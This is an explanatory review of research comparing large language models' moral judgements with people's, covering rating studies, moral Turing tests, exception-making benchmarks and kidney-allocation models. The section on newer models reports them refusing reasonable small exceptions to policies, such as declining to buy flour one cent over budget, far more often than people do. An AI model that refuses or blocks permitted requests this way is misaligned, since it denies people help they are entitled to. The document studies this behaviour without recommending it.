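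Dillion and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen did not rate acts significantly higher or lower than people did overall. They suggest that newer models may have overcome the kind of error that Grizzard and colleagues found. This test can't establish that, because exaggerated praise and exaggerated blame cancel out in the average. In the example of the five acts, the model's errors are −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, which average zero. Likewise, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of Schröder and colleagues' original scenarios have an average error of only −0.15 points, despite an average gap of 0.9.

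### The dispute about rewording

Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios remain the main evidence that a model's ratings can correlate highly with people's even when the model fails to follow a scenario's meaning. Rewording the scenarios moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average but barely moved GPT-4o-mini's. The other models' ratings shifted more, by 0.75 points for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 and 1.25 for CENTAUR, but still much less than people's. GPT-4o-mini's ratings before and after the rewording correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people's.

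Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the altered scenarios were confusing, such as one about somebody who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". When they asked people how confusing each scenario was, Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals and 1.58 for Dillion and colleagues' own rewrites. People also disagreed more about how to rate the confusing scenarios. If people cannot tell what a sentence means, their average rating is a poor standard for a model.

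The four models' errors were on average 1.08 points larger on Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios than on the originals. When Dillion and colleagues adjusted for confusion, the difference fell to 0.63 points. When they also adjusted for how much people disagreed, it fell to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Confusion probably explains part of the failure, but the evidence that it explains all of it is weak. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference runs from −0.21 to 1.08 points, so the true difference could be zero or as large as the original. Dillion and colleagues also acknowledge that people may disagree about a scenario because it is morally difficult. In that case, adjusting for disagreement would hide a real weakness in the models.

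Some failures involved sentences that are easy to understand. People gave 3.36 to someone who found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner, but −0.47 to someone who tried to locate its key. GPT-4o-mini gave the two actions 3.64 and 3.74. People disapproved of trapping stray cats (−2.78) but mildly approved of trapping rats (1.24), while GPT-4o-mini condemned both.

The two sets of rewritten scenarios also tested different things. Schröder and colleagues kept almost all the words, whereas Dillion and colleagues changed the wording along with the meaning. A model that relied too much on wording could do well on the second set and still mistake the key for the owner. A better study would use clear sentences that differ by only a word or two, and report each model's results separately. Dillion and colleagues combined the four models' results when they analysed the confusing scenarios,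 so their figures do not show whether GPT-5 did better than GPT-3.5.

The newest model in these rating studies is GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the studies provide no direct evidence about models released in 2026.

### The right direction but the wrong strength

A model can share people's preferences but hold them too strongly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared LLMs with people on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The measure for each characteristic is how much it raises a group's chance of being spared. For a choice between humans and animals, a value of 0.6 means that the humans survive in 80% of cases and the animals in 20%. A value of 0.9 means 95% and 5%. Versions of GPT-4 from March 2023 to January 2024 gave these results:

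| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| Larger groups over smaller ones | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| People obeying the law over people breaking it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit people over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

GPT-4's answers favoured the same group as people's did on five of the six characteristics, but not always to the same degree. People were almost indifferent between pedestrians and passengers, while GPT-4's answers markedly favoured pedestrians. If such a model controlled many cars, passengers would die much more often than if the cars followed people's choices.

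Some biases also seem to be stronger in LLMs than in people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Cheung and colleagues tested LLMs like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. The models consistently favoured inaction in moral dilemmas. They also answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situations were logically identical.

Asking a question in two opposite ways can separate these biases. Suppose researchers ask a model whether a nurse should report a colleague's mistake, and then whether she should keep quiet about it. If the model answers "no" and then "yes", it favours inaction both times, but if it answers "no" both times, it has contradicted itself and shown a preference for the word "no" rather than a view about the nurse.

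This second bias can change how well a model seems to agree with people. Imagine ten dilemmas in which most people favour acting in six and not acting in the other four. If the questions are about whether to act, a model that always answers "no" matches the majority in four cases. If they are about whether to refrain, it matches the majority in six. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that merely relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' responses.

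People are biased towards inaction too. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that this omission bias was stronger in LLMs, but that LLMs also gave more altruistic answers than people to problems that require collective action. So a model may give a more cautious answer than people would when asked whether to intervene, and a more generous one when asked whether to contribute to a common cause.

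Barabadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude Sonnet the same 12 scenarios that 1,675 Iranian speakers of Persian and English had judged in earlier research. Depending on the scenario, both models sometimes chose the option with the best consequences and sometimes refused to break a moral rule. This suggests that no simple label describes all of a model's verdicts, and it counts against the common assumption that AI systems always favour the best total outcome. Twelve scenarios are too few, however, to estimate reliably how often either model agrees with people.

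### The range of opinion

Average ratings don't show how much people disagree, and asking an LLM the same question repeatedly usually reproduces little of that disagreement. Schröder and colleagues asked each model for its ratings ten times. GPT-4o-mini rated executing a squad of surrendering enemy troops −4 every time, while people's ratings averaged −2.49 with a standard deviation of 2.37. In a study of dilemmas from online forums, Russo and colleagues (2025) also found that models expressed a narrower range of moral opinion than people.

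A simple way to measure such a mismatch is the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |p − q|,

where p and q are the shares of people and of model answers that fall in each category. If people split 90 to 10 over the surprise party and a model always says "not wrong", D is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. If people split 67 to 33, D is 0.33. A model that always gives the majority's verdict therefore misrepresents people most when they are closely divided.

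Dillion and colleagues think that questioning a model repeatedly is the wrong way to find out what it has learned about how people disagree. For each of their 144 scenarios, they asked each model the same question 500 times and compared the spread of its answers with people's. They also asked directly what share of people would choose each point on the scale, or what the average and standard deviation of people's answers would be. The direct questions generally gave a better match, but the best kind varied by model. GPT-5 did well when it estimated the shares, while Qwen gave usable share estimates for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did better with averages and standard deviations.

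The improvement helps researchers who want to predict survey results more than it helps the husband, because a model may be able to predict that a third of people would disagree with its answer and still not mention this to him.

Predicting an individual is harder than predicting a population. Dillion and colleagues also used an international survey about family life and gender roles, with 36 main questions and participants in 32 countries. They gave Llama 3.3 the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 500 participants from each country and asked it to answer as each person would. Its answers correlated with the participants' real ones at only 0.28, partly because people's answers are noisy and partly because people with the same age, education and religion can hold different views.

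When the same model predicted the average answer to each question in each country, the correlation rose to 0.50. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, it was 0.60. The survey's results came out after both models' training data ended, so neither could have memorised them. These correlations are much lower than those for the moral scenarios, perhaps because average answers about family life vary less than ratings of rescues and executions. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States, Italy and Hungary and least accurate for Japan.

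To test whether a model's confidence could help users spot ratings that differ from people's, Dillion and colleagues asked the GPT models how confident they were in each rating of the moral scenarios. GPT-5's confidence was lower on scenarios that divided people (a correlation of −0.44 with the spread of their ratings), but it had almost no relation to the size of GPT-5's own errors (−0.02). GPT-4o-mini made somewhat larger errors when it was more confident. Low confidence from GPT-5 may therefore be a useful sign that people disagree with each other, but its confidence does not indicate how close its rating is to theirs.

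## What do blind comparisons of AI and human answers show?

Ratings on a scale leave out the reasons behind a verdict. To compare the reasons too, researchers can show people two written answers to the same moral question, one from a person and one from an AI, and ask which is better without revealing who wrote which.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. The computer passes if the judge can't. Fifty years later, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a version about morality, the moral Turing test. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* that a machine that passed it would count as morally intelligent by some definitions.

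A machine could fail this test because its answers are better than a person's. If an LLM's answers about the surprise party were always calmer and more thoughtful, judges would soon learn to spot them. Allen and his co-authors therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges say whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if they rate its answers at least as highly as the person's.

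Both versions need judges but no theory of moral judgement. Greene and Haidt could count the judges' votes together without agreeing on how the judges reached them. The comparative test also avoids some of the problems with reference judgements, because nobody has to decide beforehand which answer is correct.

However, a pass means little if the test was too small to show that judges could tell the machine from a human. Suppose judges can pick out the machine 60% of the time. In 20 guesses they would typically be right 12 times, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in four, so the researchers could not rule out luck. With 600 correct guesses out of 1,000, they could.

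### GPT-4 against undergraduates

Aharoni and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic trial of either version. They chose five harmful actions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five that only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each action was or wasn't wrong, and two trained raters picked the best answers. The AI answers came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The researchers used its first answer to each question, but limited the answers to 600 characters because GPT-4 had originally written far more than the students.

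Of the 299 US adults who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention checks. In the first part, they read pairs of answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them. For each pair, they compared the answers on ten qualities, each time choosing one answer or saying they had no preference. The qualities included which answer they agreed with more and which writer seemed more virtuous.

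Participants agreed with GPT-4 more often than with the student, by an average of 2.1 pairs out of ten. If nobody had used the "no preference" option, that would be a split of about six to four. GPT-4's lead was about three pairs for intelligence and 1.2 for virtue, and there was no difference in compassion. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect overall (r = 0.64), but this figure mainly reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, and they did so by a moderate margin.

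GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. When the researchers asked participants who had written the answers, only seven guessed that some came from an AI.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and asked participants to identify it. Participants were right 71% of the time on average, so by this measure GPT-4 failed the original test. Their accuracy ranged from 58% for a case of arson to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop.

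When asked what differed, 70% of participants pointed to word choice and 70% to length. In their own words, about two-thirds said at least once that the computer's answers seemed more rational or less emotional. Participants gave these explanations afterwards and may not know how they identified the computer's answers. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's answers may have made them recognisable. Style may also have helped, because one model wrote all ten computer answers and participants were reading them for the second time. Anyone who recognised the model's style in one pair could look for it in the others.

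### Answers that people think came from a machine

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) put 60 questions from Greene's research to 30 people and to two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Each answer was a yes-or-no verdict with a short justification. Another 153 people, who knew from the start that an AI had written some of the answers, then read about 45 each, one at a time. They guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer, with a small bonus for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

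Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71% of the time when they came from davinci-003, the more advanced model. Davinci-003 tended to repeat the wording of the question ("it is not appropriate to…"), and participants often judged such answers to be AI-written.

Participants did not prefer human answers overall, but their agreement varied with the type of question. The figures below are differences measured in standard deviations, with both models combined.

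| Type of question | Who actually wrote the answer | Who participants thought wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| No moral stakes, such as when to buy a computer | More agreement with people (0.58) | More agreement with supposed people (0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a train | No clear difference | More agreement with supposed people (0.31) |
| Personal dilemmas, such as pushing a man off a bridge | More agreement with the AI (0.49) | More agreement with supposed people (0.50) |

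The AI's advantage in personal dilemmas need not mean that it reasoned better. It was statistically significant only for davinci-003, which was less willing than people to approve of acts like the push and gave less varied answers. Suppose 70% of people reject the push. Two people picked at random will give the same verdict with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58,

but a model that always rejects the push will agree with 70% of people. Participants would then agree with the model more often than with each other, even if its justifications were no better than theirs. Garcia and colleagues did not sort the answers by moral outlook, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate the effects of outlook and language.

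Participants' agreement was more consistently related to who they thought had written an answer. In all three types of question, they agreed less with answers they thought an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. In personal dilemmas, though, this difference was clear only among participants who read answers from davinci-002. Garcia and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to favouritism towards one's own group, in this case humans.

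Disagreeing with an answer may also have led participants to believe that AI wrote it, since the researchers asked about these beliefs but did not assign them. Words such as "lives" and "save" were associated with disagreement, and in one set of answers participants also tended to treat talk of saving and sacrificing as a sign of AI. If they expected machines to count lives, they could have disagreed with an answer first and then attributed it to AI. Only experiments that tell people the source, as some discussed later do, can separate these explanations.

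In a further test with 77 new participants, the researchers had GPT-3.5 disguise davinci-002's answers by cutting them to under 120 characters, adding occasional spelling mistakes and imitating examples from real people. Participants then guessed correctly less than 60% of the time, though still above chance, and no longer favoured the AI's answers in personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues think this probably shows that the quality of the language affects how acceptable a moral judgement seems. The evidence for that is thin, because the preference for davinci-002's answers had not been significant before the disguise either. Shortening an answer to a sentence or two can also remove reasons as well as polish.

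### GPT-4 and GPT-4o against a newspaper ethicist

Undergraduates and paid participants are fairly weak competition, especially when they have to justify 60 answers in a row. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". People recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy judged how useful the advice was on dilemmas from the column. The perceived value of GPT-4's advice did not differ significantly from that of Appiah's.

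Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found a slight advantage for the AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the researchers first compared a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements with those of ordinary participants. People rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its judgements slightly more often.

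In a second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column. They judged the advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to be more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. An early version of the paper, quoted in Scientific American, claimed that LLMs had in some respects reached "human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the magazine that such findings should be treated with some skepticism because the column's questions are so difficult.

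This comparison makes it less likely that AI answers do well only because the human answers are careless. But it involves only one human expert, who writes for a newspaper's readers as well as for the person with the problem, so a judge who prefers GPT-4o's advice may just want something more direct than a column.

None of these comparisons used a model released after May 2024. Garcia and colleagues published theirs in August 2026, but the models they used, davinci-002 and davinci-003, date from 2022. They warn that newer models might change both how often people detect the AI and how much they prefer its answers. They expect the link between how much people agree with an answer and who they believe wrote it to hold up best, because they think it depends on how people regard AI in general rather than on any one model. They say this also needs testing.

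### Does good writing pass for good morals?

In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's answers were on average 25% longer than the students' (405 characters compared with 324). They may also have been better written. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the model's apparent moral superiority to style.

One answer to the question about the husband's lie might read, "It's fine. She'll love the party and he'll tell her everything on Saturday." Another might read, "This act is not wrong. The deception is brief, serves his wife's happiness and ends in full disclosure, so it respects both her feelings and the trust between them." Both give the same verdict for nearly the same reasons, but many people might think a wiser person wrote the longer one.

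The results from Garcia and colleagues are some evidence against this explanation. Length and spelling mistakes affected who participants thought had written an answer, but did not predict whether they agreed with it. But agreeing with an answer is different from admiring its author. In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's largest leads were in intelligence and rationality, which people might well infer from polished prose. It also led by 2.1 pairs in agreement, which is harder to explain by style alone.

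*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes an attempt to control for style in what appears to be the same 2023 experiment that Terwiesch and Meincke reported. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example for its own writing. Judges showed no clear preference in that experiment and a small preference for GPT-4o in the later one, as one would expect if style mattered. But the experiments also used different models, judges and questions.

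A better experiment would vary style and reasons separately. Researchers could write good and poor reasons for the same verdict, write each in both plain and polished prose, and have different people rate each of the four versions. If people rated polished poor reasons above plain good ones, an AI's win in a blind comparison would be weak evidence about its morals.

Training on human feedback makes this problem worse, because the annotators do nearly the same task as the judges in the comparative test. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly in this way, which in effect prepared it for the test. If elegant phrasing swayed the annotators, GPT-4 would have learned to use it, and it would probably sway the judges too. The judges' approval could not reveal a bias they shared with the annotators.

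### Imitation and verification

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that a test of this kind is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system's behaviour. Because the test is based on imitation, they argue, it is open to deception and poor reasoning, and a system may even behave less well than it could. Davinci-002's disguised answers illustrate the last point. It came closer to passing the original test after another model had misspelled its words and trimmed its arguments, but these changes did not make it a better moral adviser.

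The comparative version does not reward bad spelling, but here too the judges see only the finished answer, so System B, which only looks for party words, could win with a well-phrased reply.

Arnold and Scheutz want verification instead. Designers would build a system that represents its norms explicitly and makes its decisions transparent, so that others could check how it decides. A household robot, for example, might have a readable rule that it may deceive someone only if that person would later approve. LLMs contain no readable list of rules, so someone who accepts the objection to the moral Turing test can't simply apply this alternative to them.

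Aharoni and colleagues also doubt that passing the test shows moral intelligence. GPT-4 could distinguish harmful acts from breaches of convention, but criminal psychopaths can too, and they reportedly "know the words but not the music". The researchers worry that people who find an AI's answers virtuous and trustworthy will act on its bad advice without questioning it.

### How far approval reaches

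The test still has defenders, including the philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*. In 2025 he published a reply defending the test after Diane Proudfoot had written about it. One defence is that blind approval is direct evidence that an answer is acceptable, since it shows whether people accept it. Hiding the source also keeps people's opinions of machines from affecting the result.

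This is a good reply to Arnold and Scheutz if the researchers only want to establish acceptability. When the husband asks whether most people would find his excuse reasonable, it doesn't matter whether the LLM got its answer from a principle or a stock example. Verification would not answer his question, because a system could follow its rules perfectly and still give advice that people reject.

An answer can win a comparison and still be unacceptable. If one adviser tells a man to hide an affair for his wife's sake and another tells him to blame her for it, most judges will prefer one of the answers, even though both may be terrible. To measure acceptability, researchers have to ask about each answer separately, as Garcia and colleagues did when they asked participants whether they agreed with each one.

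An average can also hide rare disasters. An LLM that gave slightly better advice than a person in 95 cases out of 100, and appalling advice in the other five, could win 95% of the comparisons and pass easily. The experiments were too small to rule out such failures. Even if people had approved of all ten of GPT-4's answers, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 26%, assuming that the ten dilemmas were a random sample of the questions people ask. If there had been 50 dilemmas and people had approved of every answer, the bound would be about 6%. Recruiting more judges would not lower either figure, because they would be reading the same answers.

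Judges can also base their approval only on what they see. They read a stranger's account of a problem, usually from one side, and seldom learn what happened when someone took the advice. Nine hundred people might like an LLM's suggestion that the husband keep the party secret because he didn't mention that his wife once walked out of a surprise party.

In Turing's version, the judge can keep asking questions, and so could find out whether the wife's dislike of surprises would change the advice. Participants in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues read one answer to each question and could not ask follow-up questions.

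## Can incomplete theories of moral judgement still help to test AI?

An incomplete theory can help a tester decide which follow-up questions to ask an AI. Suppose that, according to a theory, people tolerate rule-breaking when it doesn't defeat the purpose of the rule. The tester can write two cases that differ only in this respect, give both to people and the AI, and compare how much the answers change. The theory doesn't have to be complete, or even true, because the tester uses people's answers to judge whether the difference matters. If their answers don't change, the tester has wasted a pair of cases but has not marked the AI wrong.

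### Waiting in line

Awad and colleagues proposed a theory that people make moral judgements by combining simple rules with thinking about outcomes and agreement. They tested it on the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a line at a deli, an airport security check or a toilet, and read several reasons (from 25 in all) why someone might skip it. At the deli, for example, one customer had dropped his soup spoon and needed another, one wanted to buy a second soda, and one was diabetic and urgently needed sugar.

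Participants said whether skipping the line was acceptable in each case. They rated, from −50 to +50, how much worse or better off skipping would leave the person who did it, the people at the front, middle and back, and the line as a whole. They also said how people would fare if everyone in that situation skipped the line.

Approval of cutting in line varied by degrees with the reason for doing it. No single all-or-nothing rule, such as "never cut in" or "cut in only if you don't want what the line is for", could produce that pattern. But this doesn't prove that each person weighs up considerations, since the averages would also be graded if some people followed one rigid rule and others followed another.

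The answer to "what if everyone did it?" had a stronger link with approval than any other rating. This fits the agreement part of the theory, though someone who already disapproves of an act may also rate its consequences as worse. Half the participants rated the consequences before giving their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 cases. With only about 50 people per order at each location, a small effect could have gone undetected.

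Awad and colleagues then modelled these judgements as a network in which the facts of a case influence a person's ratings of the consequences, and those ratings influence the verdict. Some facts can also influence the verdict directly, which represents a snap judgement by rule. They used statistical tests to decide which influences to include, and found that most of the ratings affected the verdict, but the rating of the benefit to the person cutting in did not.

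They also found that the airport setting affected verdicts directly. That result is doubtful, because the airport cases mostly involved different reasons from the deli and toilet cases, and those reasons may explain the difference. The finished network shows some of the ways the factors depend on each other, so a tester can use it to choose what to vary. It is less useful for predicting how many people would let someone skip the line for a new reason.

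### From a theory to a list of questions

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses the same theory both to test AI and to try to improve it. Its test, MoralExceptQA, contains 148 short cases about three rules. Of these, 66 are about cutting in line, and 54 are about a stranger using payment or threats to get a man to damage his neighbour's property. The other 28 are about an invented summer camp rule against "cannonballing", or jumping into the pool with a big splash. That rule is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training text.

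People's answers depended heavily on the details. About 88% would let the diabetic customer order first, but only 5% would let a passenger go to the front of the line if her flight left in three hours. 87% would allow Hank to paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to stop a stranger from shooting his son, but only 3% would allow him to break the neighbour's windows for $100. The AI has to predict whether most people would allow each exception.

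The researchers also turned the theory into a series of questions called MoralCoT. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Suppose the camp bans cannonballing because the splashes ruin the children's paintings, and a child wants to cannonball on a day with no art class. The model must say what the rule is for, whether this jump would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. It sees its earlier answers when it reads each new question. Finally, it must say whether, given all this, the child may break the rule.

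Jin and colleagues scored the predictions with a measure called F1. For the answer "allowed", precision P is the share of the model's "allowed" answers that are correct, and recall R is the share of the truly allowed cases that the model finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The researchers calculated F1 for "allowed" and for "not allowed", then averaged the two, weighting each by its number of cases. People allowed the exception in 58 cases and not in the other 90. For "not allowed", a model that always gives that answer has a precision of 90/148 = 0.61 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.76. Its F1 for "allowed" is 0. The weighted average is 0.46, even though 61% of the answers are correct, so the measure penalises a model that never makes exceptions.

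The scores below are out of 100. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, answered MoralCoT's questions. Delphi++ is Delphi with extra training.

| Method | All cases | Cutting in line | Property | Cannonballing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not allowed" | 46.0 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| Random guessing | 49.4 | 44.9 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| InstructGPT alone | 53.9 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
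| Delphi++ | 58.3 | 36.6 | 70.6 | 40.8 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 6.2% is MoralCoT's lead over Delphi++ in F1 points. MoralCoT beat InstructGPT alone by 10.5 F1 points, but accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%. Most of the improvement came from the line-cutting cases, which the theory already described in detail. On the property cases, MoralCoT did no better than always answering "not allowed". Its overall score varied by about five points with the wording of the prompt.

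It isn't clear that the theory caused the gain. In its answers to the intermediate questions, InstructGPT was fairly good at identifying who would lose from an act. But on the purpose of the rule, which is central to the theory, it scored 36.6, compared with 41.5 for random answers. The methods that MoralCoT beat in the table used no intermediate questions, so another sensible list of questions might have helped as much.

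### Do newer models make exceptions?

Models several generations newer than InstructGPT have also tended not to make exceptions. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 models from 2024 and 2025 six situations where they had to decide whether to depart from a policy. The models included OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In one situation, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to spend more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. About 92% of people bought it, while the models usually refused.

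People also cared about the size of the violation. About 60% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but only 9% approved one 15 miles outside it. The models' refusal rates changed much less. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of situation and size of violation. Google's models, the most flexible, refused more often than people in 48.

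Telling a model to follow an ethical theory did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason as a consequentialist, it still refused to buy the flour, on the grounds that overspending by a cent might upset the friend. Asking models to reason step by step helped slightly. Further training on people's explanations of their decisions helped much more, and worked better than training on yes-or-no answers alone. As few as 50 explanations brought OpenAI models closer to people's decisions, even in situations unrelated to the training examples.

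People's stated reasons therefore seem to contain useful information that their verdicts lack. That doesn't mean that the trained models reason as people do, or that the explanations accurately describe how people decided. Participants said what they would do in the agent's position, but Chen and Xie's review of earlier studies indicates that people sometimes want a machine to act differently.

*ProMoral-Bench* (2026) casts more doubt on step-by-step reasoning as a general remedy. It compared ways of prompting four models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Prompts with a few solved examples scored 0.802 on a combined measure of moral judgement and safety, and 0.803 when the examples also included worked reasoning. This suggests that writing out steps adds little, though questions built on a good theory might still help more than reasoning in general.

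### Measuring the weight of each factor

A theory can also help researchers to break a model's verdicts down into the factors behind them. For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In 144 of them the question is whether someone or something caused an event, and in the other 62 it is whether an act was morally permissible. In one of the stories about causes, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on without permission, and it breaks under their combined weight. People tend to say that Billy caused the damage, because they tend to see whoever broke a rule as the cause.

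For each story, the researchers collected yes-or-no answers from 25 people, and two experts marked which factors were present. They then estimated the effect of each factor as

Δ = (average share of "yes" with the factor) − (average share of "yes" without it).

For example, if people approved of 60% of harms that would have happened anyway and 45% of those that were avoidable, Δ would be 0.15. A model with a Δ of 0.40 would be giving the same factor far more weight. Comparing averages is a little risky, because the stories came from different experiments and may differ in other respects.

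| Factor | Effect on people's approval | Effect on the models' approval |
|---|---|---|
| The harm would have happened anyway | Raises it | Raises it most in ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4 |
| The person acting uses physical force on the victim | Lowers it | Lowers it only in ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| The harm is a side effect rather than a means | Raises it | No clear effect in any model |
| The act also saves the person acting | Raises it | Lowers it in ChatGPT and GPT-4 |

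This is more informative than an overall score. GPT-4 agreed with people on 41.9% of the 62 moral stories when the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", where "ambiguous" meant that between 40% and 60% of people said yes. Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 47%, because 29 of the stories were ambiguous. The labels are also unreliable. If 65% of the population would say yes to a story, a sample of 25 people will make it look ambiguous about 37% of the time.

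A model can identify a moral factor without giving it the weight that people do. After seeing a few examples, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models identified the moral factors in a story with 70.9% accuracy, but those factors did not affect its verdicts as they affected people's. All the models in MoCa are old, but Sauter and Schirmer's 2026 comparison found the same kind of mismatch in most of the models it covered.

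Some of these mismatches are not faults in the model. Nie and colleagues suggest that we may want AI systems to be less inclined than people to favour the person acting, because a machine has no life of its own to save.

### How people described their kidney decisions

In the rule-breaking experiments and MoCa, researchers inferred what matters to people from their verdicts and ratings. In the first half of 2024, Keswani and colleagues instead interviewed 20 members of the US public about how they would decide who gets a kidney. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, said which facts about patients should count, and then explained their choice between the two patients in each of three pairs.

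Half of the participants described a threshold or other adjustment to the facts. Several cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it seemed too small, or thought that waiting time mattered only after about five years, when dialysis patients face a higher risk of death. Some facts mattered only in combination with others. For example, two participants gave weight to a patient's children only if the children were likely to be young.

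Participants also combined the facts in different ways. One looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the patients would gain a similar number. Another counted the points in each patient's favour and gave some extra weight. During the conversation, four people changed their minds about what mattered. One had said working hours were irrelevant, but then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life.

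Researchers usually model such choices with a linear formula like Boerstler and colleagues', in which each fact has a fixed weight. This can't represent someone who only cares whether a patient has any dependents at all. Suppose she values having dependents as much as five extra years of life. Her choices in two cases would be:

- Patient A has two dependents and would gain 10 years, while patient B has one dependent and would gain 12. She chooses B, because both have dependents and B gains more years.
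- Patient C has one dependent and would gain 10 years, while patient D has none and would gain 14. She chooses C, because having a dependent outweighs four years.

If each year counts as 1 and each dependent as w, choosing B requires 2w + 10 < w + 12, so w must be less than 2. Choosing C requires w + 10 > 14, so w must be more than 4. No single weight fits both choices, although her rule is simple and she follows it perfectly.

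Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, developed a two-stage model to deal with this. It learns how a person edits each fact, such as by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then compares the edited facts. The comparison might be a simple count of the facts in each patient's favour, or a weighted formula. The model predicted people's kidney allocation decisions at least as well as earlier models.

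In the interviews, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could help allocate kidneys. Some hoped it would be more impartial than they were, and one said that following a fair program's answer would spare her guilt. But 17 urged caution and wanted substantial human oversight. They worried about errors, bias against marginalised groups and a lack of empathy. One objected that AI systems "don't think like me" and so might have different priorities.

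### Must a system reach its answers as people do?

That objection is, in effect, that an AI should copy both people's judgements and the process behind them. One argument for this is that copying the process should lead to better predictions in new situations. Suppose researchers fit a linear formula to the choices of the woman in the example, using only patients with at most two dependents. The formula would give a patient with six dependents a huge advantage, while a model that had learned her threshold would not.

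Cousins and colleagues' results are only modest evidence for this argument. If ordinary models sometimes predict kidney choices equally well, a human-like process isn't necessary for predicting choices about the kinds of patient in the models' data. A stronger test would fit both kinds of model to one range of patients and compare their predictions for patients outside it.

The other main argument concerns explanations. A patient who doesn't get a kidney can dispute the reason "the other patient has a child", but can do little with a list of a thousand weights. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which people expected an AI to justify its moral decisions as fully as a person would. They also doubt that neural networks' after-the-fact explanations can show that the networks decide as people do. However, a system can be easy to follow without being human-like. A rule that always gives the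 kidney to whoever has waited longest is clear, but few of the participants decided that way.

Against copying the process, people's judgements also change with the order and wording of cases, and a faithful copy would include these errors. Cousins and colleagues leave one of them out. They require that

H(A, B) = 1 − H(B, A),

where H(A, B) is the probability of choosing patient A when A comes first. In other words, the order of the patients must not matter. The researchers describe their requirements as partly prescriptive, so even a model designed to be faithful to human thinking corrects it in places. Some participants wanted AI to do just that. One reason was that they suspected their own experience as parents made them favour patients with children.

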